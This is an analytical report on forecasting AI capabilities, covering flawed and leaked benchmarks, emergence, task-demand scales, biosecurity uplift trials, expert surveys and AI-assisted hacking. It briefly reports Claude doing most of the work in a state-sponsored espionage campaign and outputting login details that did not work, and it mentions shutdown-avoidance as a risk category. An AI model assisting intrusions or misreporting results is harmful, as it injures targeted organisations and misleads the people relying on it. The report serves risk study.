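The length of a task may explain a well-known result from 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues reported that models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger versions, and concluded that the models could not really reason about them. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves with N discs. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of eight-disc puzzles, 36% of ten-disc puzzles and less than 2% of twelve-disc puzzles. Zhou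 and colleagues rated the demands of the puzzles and attributed the failures mainly to length.

All-or-nothing scoring is fair when one mistake ruins the work, as it can in a payroll. But forecasters can see a jump in scores coming much earlier if they track the success rate per step. A model must get about 97% of steps right to complete half of its 20-step tasks, so someone who saw that rate rise from 80% to 90% in a year could expect the jump soon.

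### The dispute over emergence

In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing and larger ones did far better. They called such abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as one example. If abilities appear without warning as models grow, nobody can predict their order from earlier scores.

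Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how this can happen. Let a model's underlying score grow steadily with its size s:

z = a log s + b

If a benchmark records a pass only when a model's underlying score is above some threshold, the result switches from fail to pass at one particular model size, even when the score itself rises smoothly. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with measures that give partial credit, they found mostly smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real jumps could exist.

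Later studies found evidence on both sides. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured accuracy, the probability a model assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score. All three improved sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, so the turning point remained even with measures that give partial credit. The 2025 study of small models also found abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures, such as the length of the words a model produced.

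*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that Sun and Wang found no such turning points in a much larger sample of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. However, different teams built these models in different ways, and combining them could smooth out a sharp jump that comes at a different point for each.

These results can all be true, because a pass mark can make gradual improvement look like a jump, and averaging can hide a real jump, as it did with the small networks trained on 500 puzzles. A forecaster should therefore look for partial-credit results before concluding from a score of zero that an ability is far away. Du's finding also suggests ranking abilities by the pretraining loss at which they start to improve, but that ranking would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which were large for o1.

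### Winograd schemas and common sense

Some benchmarks measure a stand-in for an ability that nobody knows how to test directly. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense by asking what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so Levesque thought a program would need to know something about objects and containers. He named the sentences Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example.

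The best program in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge scored 58%, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models were scoring about 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the test's designers, and their colleagues accepted that models had beaten the test, but not that this settled whether they had common sense. Given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," a model that has read many similar sentences can work out that "it" means the trophy without any general understanding of objects.

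A forecaster who equated solving Winograd schemas with having common sense would have concluded that AI acquired common sense in 2019, four years before it could write a good school essay. Few people would accept that order. The same problem arises whenever forecasters use a written test to measure practical skill, such as using virology questions to measure skill in a laboratory.

### What designers leave out

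Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to specify or grade, as Wei and Cotra noted. They also look for tasks that current systems fail, because a benchmark no longer separates the best systems once they all score near the top, which researchers call saturation.

Building a benchmark from questions that current models get wrong makes later progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a designer keeps only the 500 or so that it gets wrong. Its score on the new benchmark is zero by construction. If the same model tries again, it scores about 50%, even though it hasn't changed. The effect is smaller in practice, because models get many questions wrong every time. Designers do select questions this way. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions published in 2025, screened out questions that the leading models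 of the time could answer.

A benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions affects how capable a model appears. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model correctly answered 62% of a set of questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding enough copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's score to below 40%. AI can therefore appear further behind in a field with a hard benchmark than in a field with an easy one, even if models are equally good at both.

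Many abilities have no benchmark. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks and found that most required no understanding of other people's minds and no spatial reasoning. Only about 300 of the 16,108 questions could be used to measure social understanding. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) add in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that most real jobs have no suitable set of tasks for testing a model.

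These gaps can make a forecast too late or too early. If nobody has tested a task because it seemed dull or unimportant, models may already be able to do it, and the ability will seem to arrive on the day somebody checks. A forecaster who relies on published scores will then date it too late. If nobody has tested a task because nobody can grade it, models may be bad at it with no score to show it. The forecaster may then judge it by the most similar task that can be graded and predict it too early, for example by expecting good legal advice soon after high marks on a law exam.

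### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A benchmark's scores can also be wrong for the tasks it contains. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems based on real bug reports from open-source software. A model reads the report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to do such work unaided was a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for autonomous models, so errors in the score could also affect safety decisions.

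The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the problems were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One problem's tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another problem describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

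By those figures, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have had almost no room to improve. The apparent slowdown would then be weak evidence about models' programming ability. METR's time horizon for software was still growing quickly during those months.

Leaked answers had the opposite effect. The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. Gemini could do so from only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes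 that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not.

Faulty tests made programming look further off, while leaked answers made it look nearer, and the final score does not show how much the two errors cancelled out. The errors also interacted, because a model that has memorized the official solution can pass an unfair test. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

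### FrontierMath's reputation

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the problems he had seen would resist AI for at least several years. A month later, OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3. OpenAI turned out to have paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 itself and got a score of only about 10%. But the best score reached 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

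FrontierMath's reputation came largely from its hardest problems. Epoch AI said in early 2025 that only about a quarter of the benchmark's problems were close to research, while another quarter were more like olympiad or undergraduate questions. Models could therefore score well above zero long before they could solve the kind of problem that had impressed mathematicians.

A low score is also a poor guide to how long a benchmark will last. The odds of success (successes per failure) are a better guide than the percentage. The odds rose 34-fold as the score went from 2% to 40.7%, which took about 13 months, and 23-fold as it went from 40.7% to 94%, which took about nine. They doubled every two to three months throughout. The score gained three percentage points a month in the first period and six in the second, which looks like a much larger acceleration. At that rate of doubling, models that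 score 2% on a benchmark would reach 50% in a little over a year.

Unlike the Winograd schemas, FrontierMath was a good guide to the ability it was meant to measure. OpenAI's results on unsolved problems followed within weeks of the 94% score, although a high score did not in itself prove that a model could do research.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues tried to deal with several of these distortions at once by rating the questions themselves. *Nature* published their method in 2026. It has four steps:

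1. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the question is. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions, using written descriptions of each level. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five people who rated a sample.
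3. They gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, much like METR's 50% time horizon.
4. For each model, they trained a program to predict from the 19 numbers whether the model would get a particular question right.

The levels are defined relative to people, not other models, so they don't shift when a stronger model appears. At level 3, for example, a group of 1,000 people should almost certainly include someone who can answer. The original levels were based partly on judgement, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to tie them to estimated success rates in the world's population.

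The ratings help explain why researchers disagreed for years about whether language models could reason. One small DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy half of a set of olympiad-style problems and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues found that many studies concluding that models could reason had used tests such as GSM8K, whose school arithmetic problems require little reasoning. GPQA, a set of expert science questions, mostly requires knowledge, though developers often present it as a reasoning test. Its harder version requires more knowledge but slightly less reasoning.

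They measured the predictions with a pair score like the one for order forecasts. This score is the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. The table gives averages over the 15 models.

| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| One overall difficulty rating | 73% | 70% | 70% |
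| Only how unusual, long and guessable the question is | 74% | 70% | 64% |

A single difficulty rating does clearly worse than the full set, which fits the trouble forecasters have had in comparing different fields on one scale. The last row shows that three features that have little to do with any particular ability predict a good deal of what models get right, which is a concern for benchmark designers.

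Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 88% appears to be GPT-4o's pair score on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that came true. GPT-4o's pair score on new tasks was 85%. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, at 84%, but fell to 79% on new ones.

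The method works less well for the strongest models. When Zhou and colleagues moved from familiar tasks to new benchmarks, the pair score fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for reasoning models such as o1, and by less for most others. They attribute this partly to a shortage of questions too hard for those models. Models in late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so the shortage will be worse unless somebody adds harder questions.

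### From demands to an order

Demand scales could in principle give forecasters the common measure that they lack. A task becomes possible when a model has enough of every ability it needs, so the wait depends on the slowest one:

years to wait = the largest value of (level needed − current level) / (levels gained per year)

Suppose a model is at level 5 in logic and gains one level a year. In social understanding, it is at level 3 and gains half a level a year. A proof that needs level 6 in logic and no social understanding is one year away. Settling a quarrel between neighbours, which needs level 2 in logic and level 4 in social understanding, is two years away. The model will therefore be able to write the proof before it can settle the quarrel, although far more people can settle a quarrel than write the proof.

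Some evidence supports comparing levels in this way. Zhou and colleagues used a simple formula to compare a model's abilities with a question's demands, without training a program for each model, and reached a pair score of 76% on familiar questions. But they predicted what existing models could do. A forecaster would also have to predict how fast each ability will grow, which depends on the training method. In their results, knowledge rose mainly with a model's size, while logic and social understanding improved most in models that reason at length before answering. Anyone who had projected logic ability forward from 2023 models would have missed that improvement.

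Rating the tasks is difficult too. Milestones such as "organise a wedding" are short descriptions, whereas the scales apply to complete questions. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted how well AI agents would do on programming tasks, and found that the existing code, the tests and the official solution all added information about difficulty that the problem description lacked. For a new benchmark with no results yet, the method gave only a coarse estimate. A forecaster who writes down a milestone years ahead has no code, tests or solution to work from.

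Prunty and colleagues had a similar problem with office work. Rating real tasks one by one was rarely practical, so they asked 410 employees how important each ability was for their work. Their method can indicate which jobs suit a model best. But an ability's importance is not the same as the level required, so the method can't show whether a model is good enough to do the job, which is what an arrival date depends on.

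The published scales also cover only written questions. Of the ten milestones from the 2016 survey, forecasters could use them to rate the proofs, the contest problems, the code and the essay, but no scale measures the dexterity needed to fold laundry or assemble Lego. For now, the scales would be most useful for predicting the order of written tasks that models might master within a year or two, combined with a separate estimate of how fast each ability is growing.

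## Forecasts of biological capability, test scores and laboratory results

A dangerous capability is one that could help cause large-scale harm, such as coaching an untrained person through making a virus. Testing that ability directly would be too risky, so researchers ask models written questions about laboratory work, or have novices practise related skills on safer material. In mid-2025 the two methods produced very different results for the same models.

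### A written test and a fivefold rise in risk

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, was the largest survey of expert opinion on the subject at the time. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then did so again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability. Some scenarios concerned scores on written tests, and others what non-experts could do with AI's help.

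| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular ability assumed | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts expected AI to gain these abilities between 2030 and 2040. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected the virology result only after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already achieved it by April 2025, matching the best of five teams. AI has probably also reached a second scenario, in which it gives strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

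Both of these are written abilities. Only a trial with people can settle whether AI helps non-experts make a virus. The experts forecast that written and practical abilities would arrive in the same decade, so they gave little warning that the written ones might arrive well before the practical ones.

### How o3 beat the virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. SecureBio set the human baseline by giving each virologist questions matched to their stated expertise. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the virologists averaged 22.1%. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them.

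The test's strict format helps explain why experts averaged only 22% on questions in their own field. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who used the same test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question lists four to ten statements and that the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask colleagues or a language model. If a question has seven statements and mistakes are independent, the virologists' 22% means judging about 81% of statements correctly and o3's 44% means about 89%, so o3 scored twice as high without being twice as good at judging a statement.

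According to SecureBio, models first outscored human virologists in February 2024. An expert who knew that would hardly have expected a model to take until after 2030 to match a top team. Some of the error therefore came from not knowing what models could already do. The 2022 survey of AI researchers had the same problem, as respondents predicted dates for milestones that AI had already passed.

Other biology tests showed similar progress. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the best score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled over that period. Models had passed experts on some tests but not all. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that o4-mini found 45.1% of the errors planted in laboratory instructions, compared with 38.4% for experts.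 On a separate troubleshooting test, the best model scored 76.9%, slightly below the experts' 79%.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. From June to August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial to measure uplift, testing whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and METR (2026) published an organiser's account of the trial.

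The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The organisers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks, with goals but no instructions. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, a safer stand-in for making a virus from its genetic code. In these three, participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

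| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI clearly didn't produce a large improvement on the core sequence, but with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate they actually saw, the trial would have missed a true doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, nearly two times in three.

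The rest of the evidence leans towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though only the result for growing cells came close to statistical significance, and people with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a model chosen after the trial, the researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also concludes that a large effect is unlikely and a small one plausible.

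The results for individual tasks don't show AI helping with knowledge before it helps with hands-on work. The organisers expected novices to find growing cells very hard, because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells look healthy. Novices found it much easier than expected, and AI helped most with this task. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right materials, which a model could in principle work out from text, but the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with AI asked for materials sooner, but their choices were right no more often.

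### What forecasters expected from the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table gives their median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core sequence, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

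| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, mainly because they overrated the novices. People who do this work every day may forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists were closer on how much AI would help. The ratio implied by their forecasts was the lowest of the three groups and close to the pooled analysis's later estimate of 1.42. Superforecasters judged the novices well but were further off on AI's effect. These differences are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

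Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also predicted what would happen if somebody repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast of the success rate for people with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. AI test scores have typically risen much faster than that, and forecasters have usually underestimated how fast they would rise.

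### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues measured uplift on eight sets of biology problems that people can do entirely at a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who could program, worked on the longer coding problems, each assigned to work either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

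People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, novices with AI beat the experts, who had used only the internet. Both this study and the laboratory trial gave participants o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the much larger effect at a computer than in a laboratory can't be due to newer models. The two intervals narrowly avoid overlapping, but one is for accuracy on problems and the other is for completed laboratory tasks.

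The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. A novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the good one or fail to ask the right question. A model can therefore have an ability some time before novices can benefit from it.

Six of the eight sets were questions with short or multiple-choice answers, so the study largely measured how well people answered test questions with help. It is weaker evidence about longer computer work, such as designing an experiment. In one of the long tasks, the researchers gave every novice the key scientific paper, which probably reduced the advantage of having AI.

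Together, the studies suggest that models first answered written questions better than experts, and then helped novices do so. Those two steps came so close together, and rest on such similar tasks, that the gap between them is hard to measure. The gap between answering written questions and helping with laboratory work is much clearer. By August 2025, models had not clearly helped novices complete a full sequence of laboratory work. This gap resembles the one between writing essays and doing laundry, because biologists have written far more about their experiments than anyone has recorded of the hand movements involved.

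### A wrong date or a weak test

The experts in the 2025 survey may have understood the danger and got the date wrong. If so, AI matched a top virology team at least five years earlier than they expected, and the risk of an epidemic should already be about five times as high, unless safeguards have reduced it. Alternatively, the test result may have meant less than the experts assumed. A virologist who scores 44% has usually also spent years in a laboratory and can notice, without being prompted, that an experiment looks wrong. People asked to imagine an AI that matches a team of virologists may have imagined that it had the team's other skills too.

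The survey's numbers support the second explanation. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on the written test, but at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. If a high test score is worrying mainly because it suggests that AI could help people in a laboratory, then actual help should be at least as worrying. The difference is small, and an AI that matched top virologists might also help trained scientists. Still, the experts seem to have treated a high test score as roughly as risky as a huge increase in what non-experts could do in a laboratory.

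The laboratory trial is stronger evidence. The novices used several models, including o3, which had matched the virologists, and the organisers had switched off the filters that might have blocked its answers. The condition that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold was therefore met, yet the novices showed no large benefit. Parry and colleagues' forecasters also gave a median risk of 0.3% before they saw the trial's results, although o3 had passed the virology threshold months earlier. They were a different group from the experts surveyed first, and many were superforecasters, so the two groups' figures aren't strictly comparable. But the 0.3% median suggests that these forecasters didn't think the risk had risen to 1.5%.

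The experts predicted that AI would match a team on a particular test years later than it did, which was an error regardless of the test's value. The two errors partly cancel out for someone who cares only about the final risk, but not for someone planning safeguards, who needs to know which result to wait for.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) defines its capability threshold by the outcome of a trial rather than a test score. AI crosses the threshold if it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts also rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. In Active Site's trial, which used a simpler set of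 tasks, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without it. The top of the trial's interval corresponds to about 17% success with AI against 6.6% without, so the trial narrowly fails to rule out a ten-point rise.

### Better advice in 2026

Whether better models will help beginners more depends on why a model that outscored virologists helped them so little. If the obstacle was skill that people can learn only by practice, better models might not help much. Hong and colleagues found some signs that it was. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because it showed them what to do. But the researchers also suspected that the novices used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work, although heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

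*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which materials and which method to use, and that models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. This is a reason to expect more from a repeat of the trial than the 7% that forecasters predicted, but the analysis measured only the advice, which a novice would still have to carry out.

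The virology test also overestimated the models as advisers, because its questions come from experts, who describe a problem in the right terms and include the details that matter. A beginner may leave out the detail that would have led to the right answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because earlier tests often used images chosen for publication, which may be less ambiguous than what scientists see on an ordinary day.

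Newer models still have difficulty deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, made tasks harder if a model passed them too easily, so the score is weak evidence of how often agents would choose well in ordinary work.

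The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. Because a trained biologist could often supply such a hint and a novice usually couldn't, AI may help people who already have laboratory skills before it helps beginners. Active Site's trial could not have detected this because it admitted only beginners.

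## Forecasts of cyber, persuasion and autonomy capabilities

At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how quickly AI would advance over the next year in hacking, persuasion, autonomy and biology. AI Digest ran the survey, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because the same people answered about all four dangers, their answers show which one they expected to grow first.

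### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Some experience in AI was reported by 73% of them, though usually five years or less. They were far more bullish about AI than most people. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

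In the first half of the survey, respondents predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Where OpenAI's o3 changed the best score while the survey was open, the table lists the later score as the starting score.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
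| OSWorld (computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

RE-Bench is scaled so that zero is the score of the code a model starts with and one is a baseline set by human experts. The other four scores are percentages, so they can be ranked against each other. Respondents ordered five of the six pairs correctly, but wrongly expected a higher score on SWE-bench Verified than on Cybench.

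The close match on FrontierMath was partly luck. Before OpenAI announced o3's result, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above.

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons why these were too low. Some respondents cited the benchmark's difficulty but did not extrapolate from the existing trend in scores. Others were forecasting what developers would disclose as well as what models could do. They expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model could hack might attract scrutiny.

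For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that developers were training specifically for the benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thought all three arguments were sound, and it could not fully explain why scores fell short of the forecasts. It doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, since other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's audit two months later found a higher rate, so faulty questions are a more plausible explanation than they seemed at the time.

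Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained the result, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

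### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, the company rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. One of these, model autonomy, covered abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. The months in the table come from the safety documents OpenAI published with its models.

| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
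|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose in January 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose in February 2025 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Rose in July 2025 |

The probabilities were poor, with a Brier score of 0.26 over the three settled questions, slightly worse than answering 50% to each. But the three changes happened in order of their forecast probability, starting with the highest. A random order would match one time in six, so this is only slight evidence of skill.

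Epoch AI found the forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy unsurprising because both depend heavily on programming and computer use, where respondents already expected large gains. It thought the biological forecast was low mainly because respondents underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. Many respondents had also argued that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thought they were still right. But under OpenAI's rules, helping people without expertise was enough.

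Respondents may have been less wrong about biology than the outcome suggests, because part of their error was misjudging how cautious OpenAI would be. When OpenAI first applied the high level, to its ChatGPT agent, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That summer, Active Site's laboratory trial found no large benefit for novices.

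Epoch AI concluded that forecasters predicted benchmark scores well but had mixed success with risks and real-world effects. It suggested this was partly because forecasters had less good data on those effects to extrapolate from.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

Cybench takes its tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which competitors look for a weakness in a program and prove they have found it by retrieving hidden text. Much of this work is programming, because competitors have to read unfamiliar code, work out where it doesn't do what its author intended, and write more code to test the idea. A model that learns to fix bugs therefore learns much of what it needs to exploit them.

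In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, the training that teaches a model to program and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that models had become very good at helping people hack, but that it was unclear how well they could hack on their own.

Measurements support the connection. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models completed about half of its apprentice-level security tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. The length of security tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, close to the seven months METR had found for software tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI began treating a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as high risk for cybersecurity. Only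 a year earlier, OpenAI's rating of its models' cybersecurity risk had risen from low to medium, a change to which the survey's respondents had given a 60% chance.

Attackers' use of these abilities is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made the main decisions. The group broke into only a few of the targets. Claude's output sometimes included supposedly stolen login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

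### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released urgent fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a server. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the PHP flaws were more than a decade old and that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024. Nobody could exploit those bugs at the time, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, developed attacks that worked. AI's main contribution was therefore to show that a weakness people had set aside was dangerous. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that AI also helped defenders test their repairs.

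*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the public fixes, and reports mass activity shortly after the fixes. Whittaker suggests that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. If the latter is true, OpenAI's claim about who was first becomes doubtful.

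The damage was much smaller than many had feared. Whittaker had expected a wave of mass hacking but reported nine days after the release that there had been none at first, though millions of sites and servers still lacked the fixes. The maintainers had quietly given fixes to the largest hosting companies before the announcement, and the flaws were hard to exploit. Many sites went offline on 21 October because their operators shut them down as a precaution. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession had overreacted.

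A forecaster who correctly predicted that AI would help find ways into most of the web, without considering defenders, might well have greatly overestimated the damage. The harm depends on how fast defenders act, and AI can speed up their work too.

### Altman's order forecast about persuasion

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. His forecast predicts an order but gives no dates. It is also hard to score, because he did not say whether "superhuman" meant better than a typical person or better than the best campaigner.

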